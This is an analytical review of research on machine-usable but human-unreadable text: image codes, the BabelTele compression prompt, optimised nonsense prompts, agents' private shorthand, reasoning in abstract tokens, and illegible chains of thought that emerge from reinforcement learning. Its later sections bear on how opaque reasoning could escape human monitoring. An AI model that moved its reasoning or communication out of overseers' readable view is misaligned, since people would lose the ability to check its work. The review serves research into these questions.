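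To find out which kind of unreadability a code has, researchers can reward readable text, keep its length and everything else the same, and see whether the scores fall. Saifullah, Wen and colleagues (2023) came close to doing this in *Seeing in Words*. They got BLIP, a captioning model, to produce a few words from which a linear classifier could identify a picture's ImageNet class. They trained only the classifier and a set of prompt vectors that steer BLIP. At test time, the classifier received only the average of the words' embeddings.

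Saifullah and colleagues report that this training often produced mostly unreadable text with many repeated words. For example, the text for a photograph of a soldier began "rifle gun rifle rifle". Averaging discards word order, so shuffling the words of a grammatical sentence does not change this classifier's output. The researchers tried three remedies: a loss that penalises similar words, a loss that favours text to which a language model assigns high probability, and a rule against using a word twice.

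| Text given to the classifier | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BLIP's ordinary caption | 42.8 |
| Trained words, no readability measures | 67.1 |
| + loss against similar words | 68.9 |
| + loss for likely text | 64.0 |
| + no repeated words | 62.1 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether each remedy was added to the ones before it. The training loss for likely text lowered accuracy modestly, by 4.9 percentage points if so and 3.1 if not. The training loss against similar words improved accuracy, and in their own manual check, Saifullah and colleagues found that it also gave the best balance between readable and useful text. Training could therefore remove much of the repetition without lowering accuracy. The rule against repeats may reduce accuracy less than the results suggest, because the rule applied only after training, when the classifier had already learned from text with repeats.

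Ordinary captions did far worse than any of the trained versions, but they are a poor measure of how much fluency hurts performance, because BLIP generated them to describe the scene. For a picture labelled "trombone", its caption mentions children sitting in front of a bass.

Real words can also mislead. For a photograph labelled "lab coat", BLIP's caption describes three people in a lab, while the trained system produced "three fish oyster aquarium", followed by more mentions of oysters. The paper doesn't include the classifier's label for this picture, but a classifier could in principle learn to associate such a combination with lab coats. A person who trusted the words would then be wrong about the picture.

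### What text alignment costs in newer tokenisers

Image tokenisers from 2025 and 2026 are often trained with objectives that bring the code closer to text. They provide further measurements of what is lost by doing this, but people can rarely read the codes described as "text-aligned". *VoT* (2026) has a loss labelled "Semantic Readability", which rewards a code when a frozen vision-language model can predict the picture's caption from it. This measures whether a model can use the code, not whether a person can read it. *V2Flow* (2025) represents each visual token as a weighted mixture of a language model's whole vocabulary, then matches the mixture to an entry in a separate visual codebook. No single word therefore stands for any part of the picture.

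Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision as a Dialect*, took 65,536 word embeddings from the language model Qwen2.5 and multiplied them all by one trained matrix to make a codebook. Every entry comes from a word, but training can move it far from that word's meaning, and the language model receives the entries as numbered image tokens. They compared several kinds of image input by training language models on the same amount of data and combining the results of four tests of image understanding into one score:

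| Image input | Understanding score |
|---|---|
| Code trained to rebuild pixels | 74.2 |
| Text-aligned code, random starting embeddings | 91.1 |
| Text-aligned code, word-derived starting embeddings | 92.9 |
| Continuous features | 94.4 |

The text-aligned code scored only 1.5 points below continuous features and far above the pixel code. Initializing the language model's image embeddings from words added 1.8 points, a small part of the lead over the pixel code. The encoder, SigLIP2, probably contributed more because it had already learned from image-text pairs.

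Han and colleagues' code does not hold enough detail to redraw a picture by itself, so a separate image generator has to fill in the rest. *SemHiTok* (2025) found the same limit. It trained a codebook to reproduce the features of a text-aligned encoder, tried to rebuild the original pictures from the codes, and concluded that the codes lacked pixel information.

Results are mixed when training rewards both reconstruction and a link to text. *Towards Improved Text-Aligned Codebook Learning* (2025) tied the codebook to words, phrases and sentences from long captions. With 256 tokens and 1,024 entries, as in the VQ-GAN it started from, FID improved from 14.45 to 10.32 on everyday scenes and from 5.66 to 5.03 on faces. In Li and colleagues' UniTok experiment, however, the caption objective made reconstruction worse. The balance between the two objectives may explain some of this disagreement.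 *QLIP* (2025) found that the two objectives differed by several orders of magnitude and improved at different rates. It had to train in two stages and froze the visual encoder for the second.

These papers measure what an image code loses when it is made easier for a model to connect with text. None of the results above includes a test with human readers, so it is still unknown what a code loses when it is made readable to people, apart from the few points in "Seeing in Words".

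Readability also seems to play little part when developers choose a code. *Towards Multi-Task Multi-Modal Models* (Yu, 2024), a thesis by SPAE's first author, moves from words to a large learned vocabulary for generating and compressing video. The open model family in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses a codebook of 131,072 entries trained only to rebuild pixels. The developers compared options on reconstruction quality, the number of tokens per picture and support for different image shapes. Another approach is to leave the code unchanged and look for descriptions afterwards. *LatentLens* (2026) does this with the vectors inside a language model, and matched the vector for a patch of a church tower to the phrase "large tower with clocks".

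## Text that models can use and people can barely read

The image codes in the previous sections all depended on a trained encoder. Current language models can also write hard-to-read text when asked, and other models can answer questions from it. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this text BabelTele in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*. They used a short prompt to have a model compress a document into as few tokens as possible for "another equally intelligent LLM" (large language model) rather than a person.

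The prompt has four instructions. The model should pick the most information-dense words from any human language. It may replace conjunctions and long sentences with emoji, mathematical symbols and punctuation. Any language model should be able to understand the result without a codebook, and the result should keep every detail. Zhu and colleagues did not train a model or change a tokeniser.

The newsletter arxiviq, in a summary with the same title as the paper, prints a short example, which compresses a description of photosynthesis:

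> 光合: CO2+H2O::(ox/red)<>O2!+Glucose.💧-e-,CO2+e-

The first two characters begin the Chinese word for photosynthesis. The last part means that water gives up electrons and carbon dioxide gains them. Someone who remembers school chemistry could work out most of this. The newsletter counts 11 tokens, down from 45, but 11 is surely too low. Text that looks short to a person can still take many tokens, and a typical tokeniser would need about 11 for "CO2+H2O::(ox/red)" alone.

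A longer example in the paper compresses a Chinese appeal judgment about a late property title. The buyer becomes π, and the developer and three other defendants become Δ, as in American lawyers' notes. A house emoji stands for the flat. Dates and sums of money stay in ordinary digits.

This example also casts doubt on the instruction to keep everything. The source excerpt writes the names in English, but the compressed text writes them in Chinese characters. Many characters share a pronunciation, so a compressor that had only the English version would have had to guess which ones to use. The buyer is Wan Xiaxia in the source and 万小霞, pronounced Wan Xiaoxia, in the compressed text. The compressor may have corrected a typing error or introduced an error, and a model that receives only the compressed text cannot tell whether the name was a guess.

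### What 99.5% fidelity measures

The headline result is 99.5% "semantic fidelity" at 27.9% of the original length. Fidelity is a ratio of two scores on the same questions:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the compressed text}}{\text{accuracy with the original text}}$$

The compressor does not see the questions, so it cannot keep only the answers, which makes this a reasonably demanding test. But the ratio does not measure the loss of details that no question covers, so it does not show that 99.5% of the content survives.

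The abstract does not name the experiment behind the headline figure, but the figure matches one result on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.86% with the original passages and 94.39% with passages compressed by either GPT-5.4 or Claude itself. The test had 214 questions, so the drop of about half a percentage point is a difference of one right answer, from 203 to 202. Several other pairs of models did far worse.

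Even a text that conveyed nothing would have a fidelity ratio of about 26%, because each question has four options and a model guessing at random would score about 25%.

### How far the text is from ordinary English

Zhu and colleagues measured how BabelTele text differs from ordinary prose, using ten QuALITY passages. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the BabelTele versions and ordinary summaries for comparison.

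| Measure | Original | Summary | BabelTele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Llama-3-8B | 9.63 | 11.32 | 176.60 |
| Perplexity, Qwen3-8B | 14.94 | 15.22 | 301.22 |
| Perplexity, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.67 | 7.75 | 108.95 |
| Dale–Chall score (higher is harder to read) | 10.28 | 13.51 | 16.70 |
| Words that Dale–Chall counts as difficult | 35.97% | 56.34% | 80.19% |

Good compression should raise perplexity a lot, because a compressor leaves out the predictable parts of the prose. In bits, Llama's average surprise per token rose from $\log_2 9.63 \approx 3.3$ to $\log_2 176.60 \approx 7.5$. If a text of 1,000 tokens shrank to 279 at these rates, it would lose 72% of its tokens but only 36% of its total surprise, which would fall from about 3,270 bits to 2,080. This is only an illustration, because the length and the perplexity may come from different tests. Some of the remaining surprise is unrelated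 to content, because Llama also cannot predict which language or symbol the compressor will choose next.

The Dale–Chall formula is a weak measure here. It rates English prose, largely by the share of words that are not on a list of familiar ones, so it would also rate a Chinese newspaper as very hard to read. The test with human readers matters more because, as Zhu and colleagues accept, the formula describes only the surface of the text.

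### The test with human readers

University students, paid to fill in questionnaires, read either the original or the BabelTele version of a passage and answered its three multiple-choice questions. With ten passages, there were 30 questions in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions in three separate runs. Zhu and colleagues show the accuracies in a chart, for which arxiviq gives these values:

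| Reader | Original | BabelTele |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 56.1% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 98.7% |

Gemini's figures may be wrong. It answered 30 questions three times each, and no whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives 98.7%. Zhu and colleagues also write that Gemini "maintains high accuracy", an odd description of a rise of almost nine points. The newsletter may have swapped the two values. It makes a similar mistake elsewhere, reporting that GPT-5.4 kept roughly 75% of a text that the model had shortened by roughly 75%. If Gemini's values were swapped, its accuracy fell by 8.7 points, still much less than the students' drop of 20.3.

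The students scored only 56.1% even on ordinary English, which suggests that many of them hurried or found the long passages difficult. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many students there were or which languages they knew. With BabelTele, the students scored 10.8 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Without the number of answers, we cannot tell whether they partly understood the text or the difference was just chance.

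The students also didn't get the summaries, so their drop reflects both the strange notation and any detail the compressor removed. Gemini's high score suggests that the text kept most of the details needed for these questions, so the notation is the likelier cause. However, Gemini had an advantage because it was reading text it had written itself.

A different group of people might do much better, because the symbols are public. They could look up the Chinese characters in a dictionary, the formulas in a chemistry book, and π and Δ in a law student's notes. A patient reader who knew English and Chinese could probably recover much of the appeal judgment in an hour. In this respect, BabelTele is closer to Morse code than to the output of a VQ-VAE.

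A reader who knows the symbols may still not know how they fit together. In one of the paper's alternative prompts, Zhu and colleagues tell the compressor to use "A>B" for containment or comparison, while in others ">" separates the steps of a process. The reader sees only the compressed text and has to infer the meaning from context. Models and people face the same ambiguity, but a current model has seen far more notations than almost any person.

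### Whether the questions need the passage

Zhu and colleagues do not report a control in which a model answers the questions without the passage. This control is needed because a model may guess some answers from the wording of the questions alone, as with the questions about pictures. QuALITY has also been public since 2022, so some models' training data may include the passages or even the answers. If a model could score 70% without the passage, a fidelity of 75% would mean the compressed text had added almost nothing.

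GPT-5.4 answered the same 214 QuALITY questions using three versions of the passages. It scored 94.39% with the originals, 92.52% with its own compressed versions and 70.56% with versions by Kimi, a Chinese model family. Unless Kimi's versions misled it, GPT-5.4 could not have scored much above 70% without a passage. At least 22 points of its score with its own compressed versions would then have come from that text, which is good evidence that the text is usable.

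A stronger control would give the model the compressed version of a different passage. Using newly written passages would control for memorisation, and a comparison with ordinary English cut to the same number of tokens would show how much the unusual notation contributes.

### Transfer between models

Zhu and colleagues tested whether BabelTele is a private shorthand, usable only by the model that wrote the text. They had each of six models answer the QuALITY questions from texts compressed by each of the six. The table shows percentage accuracy, with a row for each reader and a column for each writer.

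| Reader | Original | DeepSeek's text | Gemini's text | GPT-5.4's text | Claude's text | Qwen's text | Kimi's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| Gemini | 97.2 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| Claude | 94.9 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen | 94.4 | 77.6 | 83.6 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
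| Kimi | 93.0 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 72.0 | 68.7 |

Accuracy depends more on the writer than on the reader. Averaged over all six readers, accuracy ranges from 72% with Kimi's texts to 92% with GPT-5.4's. Averaged over all six writers, the best reader is only about 8 points ahead of the worst.

Models also had no consistent advantage with their own texts. Gemini got more from its own texts than any other reader did, but Kimi did worse with its own texts than every other reader. The low scores in the Kimi column therefore probably reflect lost or ambiguous information rather than a notation that only Kimi understands.

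GPT-5.4 may have succeeded as a writer partly because it compressed less. On 180 samples from LongBench v2, another test with long documents, it removed roughly 75% of the text, while Gemini removed more than 95% and the others between 80% and 90%. If they compressed the QuALITY passages similarly, readers of GPT-5.4's texts had about five times as much text to work from as readers of Gemini's. Compression alone does not explain Kimi's low scores, because Gemini's texts were shorter and still scored higher.

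Larger models were not reliably better at reading the compressed texts either. Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini's compressed texts to five Qwen models, which scored 10.75 to 14.95 points lower than they did with the originals. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 80.84% and the 397-billion-parameter model scored 79.91%, a difference of two questions.

Low-quality compressed texts also made the reader models write more reasoning before answering. GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 59 tokens of reasoning per question with the original passages, 65 with its own compressed texts and 213 with Kimi's. DeepSeek's reasoning grew from 473 tokens to 2,493 with Kimi's texts. Zhu and colleagues think the models need extra steps to find or reconstruct evidence that compression made harder to access. The extra reasoning offsets part of the reduction in input tokens.

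### The gain over a readable summary

Zhu and colleagues compared BabelTele with ordinary summaries, which people can read, and with LLMLingua-2, which deletes the less informative tokens from a text. They ran 116 tests on 2,128 QuALITY questions and 2,586 questions about council meetings. BabelTele lost less accuracy than either alternative as the texts got shorter. Its advantage was moderate on QuALITY and clear on the meeting questions, even though LLMLingua-2 had been trained on similar meeting data.

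They used thirteen prompts for these tests, to show that the effect did not depend on one wording. At least two of the prompts are identical as printed, and some contain no instruction to ignore human readers or to mix languages. Those prompts are for structured notes with English labels, such as "Config" and "Except", which a programmer could probably follow. The results therefore suggest that dense, structured text works better than prose summaries, but they don't separate the effect of density from the effect of being hard to read.

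The comparison on agent memory has actual scores for both. The agent is a model that keeps notes from earlier conversations, which it can store as full text, summaries or BabelTele. The benchmark, LoCoMo, has ten long conversations, each with dozens of sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro compressed each session separately. For each question, a search picked the four most similar sessions, and Gemini answered from those. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

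| Stored form | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 2,819.5 | 64.81% |
| Summary | 1,365.6 | 61.05% |
| BabelTele | 1,382.2 | 62.53% |

BabelTele scores 1.48 points higher than the summaries and uses slightly more tokens. If the answers were independent, a gap of this size would reach two standard errors only with about 8,600 questions per method. The test used the same questions for both methods, which lowers that number, but Zhu and colleagues report neither the number of questions nor a margin of error. In this test, keeping the notes readable lowered the score very little, if at all.

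Two other experiments lack a comparison with summaries. In the first, two agents worked on research tasks and exchanged compressed messages. When both agents used Gemini, the messages took 39% fewer tokens and the final scores were 96.6% of those without compression. When one agent used GPT-5.4, the messages took 44% fewer tokens and the final scores were 99.7% of those without compression.

The second used questions about collections of computer code that averaged 1.65 million tokens, several times more than the models could take in. Zhu and colleagues compared cutting off the excess with having Gemini compress the whole collection in pieces. Compression raised accuracy from 55.17% to 62.07% for Qwen3.6-Max, from 62.07% to 72.41% for GLM-5.1 and from 44.82% to 48.28% for Kimi. These scores would fit a set of 29 questions, in which case the gains would be two, three and one question. Cutting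 off most of the input is also easy to beat, and readable summaries might have done as well as the compressed text.

### Nonsense prompts found by optimisation

A model that writes BabelTele draws on conventions that people invented. An automatic search can arrive at much stranger text, because it keeps any token that improves a score. *RLPrompt* (2022) describes one such search. A policy network, which is a network trained to make a series of choices, picks the tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$ of a prompt one at a time. A language model then receives the finished prompt $\hat{z}$ together with a task input $x$ and produces an output $y$, which earns a reward $R$. Training adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to raise the reward:

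$$\max_\theta \; R\big(y_{LM}(\hat{z}, x)\big), \qquad \hat{z} \sim \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

In the second expression, the policy chooses each token based on the ones before it. The reward depends only on how well the language model does the task, so nothing favours prompts that people can understand. The method needs no gradients from the language model, so it also works on models such as GPT-3 that ran only on a company's servers.

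Such a prompt needs to convey much less than a BabelTele text. It only has to steer a model towards a task the model can already do, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, and a few suggestive tokens may be enough for that. A compressed court judgment has to include names, dates and sums that the model could not guess.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports that many ordinary prompts have a nonsense counterpart that leads a model to respond in much the same way. The counterpart may share few words with the original, and a person can't use grammar or a dictionary to work out what it means.

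These strings also transfer between models, though less dependably than ordinary language would. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), which reviews earlier research, reports that prompts found by a search on one model work to some degree on others, including much larger ones. It also describes tests in which researchers shuffled the tokens. In one comparison, shuffling harmed optimised prompts more than natural ones. In another, optimised prompts were more robust to shuffling, less robust or about equally robust, depending on the model family. These mixed results rule out treating the strings simply as unordered sets of hints.

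Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, went further and used such strings as training data. They searched for an unnatural equivalent of each instruction in LIMA, a small, high-quality set of instructions with responses. They then fine-tuned one copy of a model on the unnatural instructions and another on the originals, and compared their answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction-following. A win rate of 50% would mean that the copies were equally good. They report that the copy trained on unnatural instructions had a win rate of 49.78% for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B, an average of 49.71%.

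Models could perform equally well after training without understanding the unnatural instructions. Only the instructions changed, so the responses could have taught the models a good answering style even if the instructions had conveyed nothing. More direct evidence of understanding comes from models that answer questions about an unnatural text. Duan and colleagues found that the models largely ignore irrelevant tokens, combine the relevant ones and infer the meaning from context. On this account, an unnatural string is a set of keywords mixed with filler, somewhat like SPAE's code for the espresso machine. A person who knew which tokens mattered might guess the subject.

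This would also help explain the transfer. Models trained on similar text should respond similarly to the same keywords, whereas a token that worked only because of a quirk in one model's weights would probably fail on another. LQAE's strings may have transferred between models for the same reason. BabelTele's transfer is easier to explain, because Chinese words, chemical formulas and logical arrows appear in every large model's training data.

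Language models can also drift away from ordinary usage without being asked to. ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, a Czech news report based on coverage in The Guardian, describes a study by the New York laboratory Emergence. Agents built on models from several companies worked together for days, coined new expressions and adopted one another's. One agent, running on an Anthropic model, wrote "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The researchers said this meant a paper had become more accurate by passing three independent reviewers.

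Every word in that sentence is common English, but to understand it a reader needs the earlier conversation in which "cold hands" came to mean reviewers. The researchers found that the agents' exchanges became harder for people to follow the longer they went on. The news report has no figures on how well a model from outside the group understood such phrases. Testing this would show whether the agents had developed a private code or were writing metaphors that any capable model could work out.

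## Reasoning written in tokens that people cannot read

The unreadable strings described so far stood for something that already existed, such as a photograph or a court judgment, but a language model can also write unreadable text for its own use while it works on a problem. The model normally writes its chain of thought, the tokens that come before its answer, in ordinary language. This can run to thousands of tokens, and each one takes computing time. Much of the text only keeps the sentences grammatical, so a shorter notation could reduce the computing time.

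In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to reason in 64 new tokens that had no assigned meaning, a method they call Abstract Chain-of-Thought. Their opening example is to find the distance from A to B when a car drives there at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in all. With ordinary reasoning, the model writes the equation d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4 and solves it in eight steps. With abstract tokens, it writes "C AE F A BB D G BA H AC B AD F" and then gives the right answer, 120 km. The letters are only names for the tokens.

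### How the training works

The new tokens are useless at first because their embeddings start as random vectors. A warm-up stage gives them a function, and reinforcement learning then improves how the model uses them.

The warm-up draws on 600,000 examples, each with a problem, written reasoning and an answer. It has three rounds of two phases. In the first phase, a training sequence contains the problem, the written reasoning, a string of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. Normally, every position in a language model can draw on all earlier ones through attention. Ramji and colleagues block some of these connections with a mask:

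| Position | Can it use the problem? | Can it use the written reasoning? | Can it use the abstract tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract token | Yes | Yes | Yes, the earlier ones |
| Answer | Yes | No | Yes |

The answer can therefore benefit from the written reasoning only through the positions of the abstract tokens. In the first round, for a reasoning step of $n$ tokens, the procedure inserts between 1 and $n/2$ abstract tokens and draws each one at random from the 64 with equal probability. From the second round on, the model writes the abstract tokens itself, given both the problem and the written reasoning.

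The second phase, self-distillation, prepares the model to work without the written reasoning. The model writes a string from the problem alone and is then trained to produce that string followed by the correct answer. While the model writes the string, the software restricts it to the 64 tokens and an end marker. After 128 tokens, the software forces the end marker, and the model writes its answer in ordinary text.

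In the reinforcement learning stage, the model makes several attempts at each problem, each with its own string and answer. Another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scores the attempts from 0 to 10. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each score $R_k$ with the others in its group:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If four attempts score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.4, so the values of $A_k$ are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then raises the probability of every token in the best attempt, including the abstract ones, and lowers it for every token in the worst. The scoring instructions cover the helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, relevance and safety of the response, and nothing in them favours abstract tokens that a person could understand.

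### Accuracy and length

Ramji and colleagues compared the method with several others. One inserts copies of a single meaningless "pause" token to give the model more computation before it answers. Another, stepwise internalisation, gradually removes the written steps during training. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

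| Training | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Tokens | HotpotQA F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 1,205 | 51.1 | 527 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 | 49.0 | 173 |
| Answers without reasoning | 85.8 | 394 | 51.3 | 331 |
| Stepwise internalisation | 88.6 | 169 | 52.7 | 136 |
| Written reasoning | 89.8 | 1,522 | 54.8 | 679 |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 | 58.1 | 735 |
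| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 | 118 | 49.0 | 149 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0 | 173 | 53.7 | 174 |
| Abstract tokens, both stages | 90.8 | 144 | 58.8 | 171 |

On MATH-500, the full method scores 1.8 points below the best result with written reasoning. That is nine problems, or about one standard error, so the two may be equally accurate. The full method scores five points above training on answers without reasoning, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Results were similar for the larger Qwen3-32B, which scored 94.6% with abstract tokens and 95.0% with written reasoning.

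It is harder to tell how much the abstract tokens themselves contribute. After the warm-up alone, they do slightly worse than stepwise internalisation on MATH-500, and most of the later gain comes from reinforcement learning. The comparison did not combine stepwise internalisation or training on answers alone with reinforcement learning, which might have let them catch up. The pause tokens are also a weak control because they had neither the warm-up nor reinforcement learning.

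The paper's headline figure of 11.6 times fewer "reasoning tokens" is 1,671 divided by 144, and both counts include the response as well as the reasoning. Some of the reasoning can also move into the response. When the problem was to sum $n^2/2^n$ over all positive $n$, the model's response named the identity it used and substituted ½ into it, which anyone with some mathematics could check. For a problem about counting five-digit numbers whose digits add up to 20, the response gave the correct total, 1,116, but no working.

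On AIME'25, a set of competition problems whose answers are whole numbers, the full method averaged 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of these were abstract tokens, so the model wrote about 3,300 tokens of ordinary text, which presumably contained most of its working. Its accuracy was 24.4%, against 25.6% for written reasoning with 9,343 tokens. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, gives better evidence that abstract tokens can replace written reasoning. There the method scored 50.5% with 174 tokens in total, and written reasoning scored 51.5% with 1,382.

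Ramji and colleagues switched off Qwen3's built-in thinking mode for all these tests, so the comparison is with written reasoning that they trained the model to produce. They accept that so few tokens may not be enough for long problems.

In one example from the appendix, the prompt describes a triangle ABC with sides a = 13, b = 14 and c = 15, and asks for the altitude from vertex A to side b. In the standard labelling, A is one end of side b, so the question makes no sense. The model that reasoned in English detected this problem, took the question to mean side BC, and stated this interpretation in its response. The model with abstract tokens simply treated BC as the side of length 14 and gave the same answer, 12. Readers of its output cannot tell whether it had detected the contradiction.

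### What shuffling the tokens shows

To test whether token order matters, Ramji and colleagues shuffled the string the model had written before letting it answer. For written reasoning, they shuffled whole lines. In another test, they cut the reasoning off after 32 tokens. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500. In two rows, the normal scores differ slightly from the main results.

| Reasoning | Normal (%) | Shuffled (%) | First 32 tokens (%) |
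|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 89.8 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| Written, with reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 81.6 | 80.8 |
| Abstract, warm-up only | 87.4 | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| Abstract, both stages | 90.6 | 82.8 | 84.6 |

Order matters. When the strings were shuffled, the fully trained model scored 82.8%, less than the model trained on answers without reasoning. Shuffling lowered the score by 4.2 points before reinforcement learning and by 7.8 points after, so reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to order.

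This result is weaker evidence than Ramji and colleagues suggest. They call it compelling evidence of "learned compositional behavior", meaning that the tokens combine somewhat as words do in a sentence. But shuffling the digits of a telephone number also makes it useless, even though the digits have no separate meanings that combine into a message. The model may also have done worse simply because training never included shuffled strings, so the input was unfamiliar.

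A useful control would give the model a string it had written for a different problem. The tokens would be in a familiar order but would contain nothing about the new problem. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the string would be little more than a routine step before the answer. A large drop would mean that the string carries information specific to the problem, although it still wouldn't show what any given token means.

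Varying the size of the vocabulary gives better evidence about whether the choice of tokens matters. Ramji and colleagues repeated the training with vocabularies of 1 to 512 abstract tokens. Scores rose as the vocabulary grew, then levelled off or declined slightly. On HotpotQA, the rise was almost linear up to 64 tokens. With a single token, strings can differ only in length, so having several tokens to choose from evidently helps. The tokens might stand for concepts, or they might only mark positions in the string.

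Reinforcement learning also made the token frequencies more like those of words. One token, F, became much more common than the rest, and many were rare. In the image codes discussed earlier, by contrast, most tokens occur about equally often. Ramji and colleagues suggest that the model reuses some tokens for common concepts and reserves others for rare ones, but they don't identify any such concepts. The skewed distribution is weak evidence for them, because random typing on a keyboard with a space bar also produces "words" with roughly Zipfian frequencies.

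### Why the token string is not the whole record

A choice among 64 tokens conveys at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, so a string of 128 tokens conveys at most 768 bits, or 96 bytes. Allowing shorter strings adds only about 0.02 bits. At the earlier estimate of 4.6 bits per word for English captions, 768 bits would hold about 167 words. That is enough to summarize a solution, though uneven use of the tokens lowers the real capacity.

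But when the model writes its answer, it uses information from hidden states as well as the names of the tokens. A hidden state is a vector that each layer of the network computes at each position, from the token there and everything the position can attend to. A single vector of 4,000 values at 16 bits each takes up 64,000 bits, about 83 times the limit for the whole string. Token F may have quite different hidden states in a geometry problem and in a request for advice.

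In the first round of the warm-up, the strings are random, so apart from their length they contain nothing about the written reasoning. Whatever the answer learns from that reasoning has to come through the hidden states. Ramji and colleagues express the limit on this flow as

$$I(C; Y \mid X, Z) \le I(C; H \mid X, Z)$$

where $C$ is the written reasoning, $Y$ the answer, $X$ the problem, $Z$ the abstract string and $H$ the hidden states at its positions. The left side is the information that the answer and the written reasoning share once the problem and the string are known. If the string were the only channel between them, this would be zero. The inequality instead allows as much as the hidden states can carry.

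When the trained model is in use, it has no written reasoning to draw on, and its hidden states depend only on the problem, the string and the model's weights. Someone who has all three can run the model again and compute the same hidden states, apart from small rounding differences. The hidden states contain the results of computation, which might include a solved equation, and the string need not show those results at all.

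Pause tokens are the extreme case because a fixed number of identical tokens conveys no information, but the extra positions give the model more room to compute. Earlier work reviewed by Ramji and colleagues found that this can improve reasoning, although adding pause tokens late in training lowered Qwen3-8B's scores in their own experiments.

### A code for part of the written reasoning

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Token Assorted*, tied their codes more closely to ordinary text. They trained a VQ-VAE on worked solutions. Its encoder turns each chunk of 16 text tokens into one of 1,024 codes, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the chunk from the code and a vector summarising the problem. They then fine-tuned Llama models on solutions in which codes replaced the beginning of the reasoning and the rest stayed in English.

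The number of replaced text tokens varied randomly between examples, up to 256, so a solution had at most 16 codes. This let the model adapt to the new symbols in a single stage of training, with much of the surrounding text still familiar.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were as follows. The average covers seven mathematics tests, including GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Form of the reasoning in training | GSM8K (%) | Average of seven tests (%) |
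|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| All codes | 19.9 | 15.0 |
| All text | 80.1 | 33.4 |
| Codes first, then text | 84.1 | 37.9 |

The mixed version beat full text by 4.5 points on average (the paper's text gives 5.3, which doesn't match its table). It shortened the output by 17% across three model sizes. The largest single gain, 13.3 points on questions from a Chinese university entrance exam, represents only four more correct answers on a 30-question test. In a separate test of logical reasoning, GPT-2 improved from 77.5% to 96.2%.

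Su and colleagues found that replacing all of the reasoning with codes worked badly. They think that when only part is replaced, the remaining text helps the model interpret the codes. Ramji and colleagues at IBM had more success with full replacement, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Su's team trained its code to rebuild the text, while Ramji's team trained its abstract tokens to help produce the answer. The IBM models could also put some of their working into the response. It isn't possible to say which difference mattered most.

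In their impact statement, Su and colleagues argue that their decoder reduces safety concerns about opaque tokens because it can turn the codes back into readable text. The abstract tokens have no such decoder. But each code holds only 10 bits, while ordinary English in the BabelTele tests averaged about 3.3 bits per token for Llama-3-8B, or roughly 52 bits for a chunk of 16 tokens. Worked solutions take fewer bits because they are more predictable, especially for a decoder that is also given the problem. Even so, by the paper's formulas, the decoder can produce at most 1,024 different chunks for any one problem, so it will often have to guess at exact numbers and wording. The main results don't measure how accurately it restores the text.

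### Unreadable reasoning that nobody designed

Both of these systems are deliberate attempts to replace written reasoning, but unreadable text has also appeared in models that developers left to reason in ordinary language. Many current models learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it does nothing to keep the reasoning readable.

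In 2025, Arun Jose measured how often this happens by giving 14 models the GPQA-Diamond science questions. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1. He split the longer chains of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had each chunk graded for illegibility. Chunks graded 3 contained some condensed language, and those graded above 5 were hard to follow.

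All the reasoning models except Claude sometimes produced illegible text, but those that did always returned to readable language for the answer. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1 and R1-Zero, almost never produced illegible text. This suggests that reinforcement learning is the cause. Illegibility increased as a chain of thought went on, and it was more common on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for length. It had little to do with model size.

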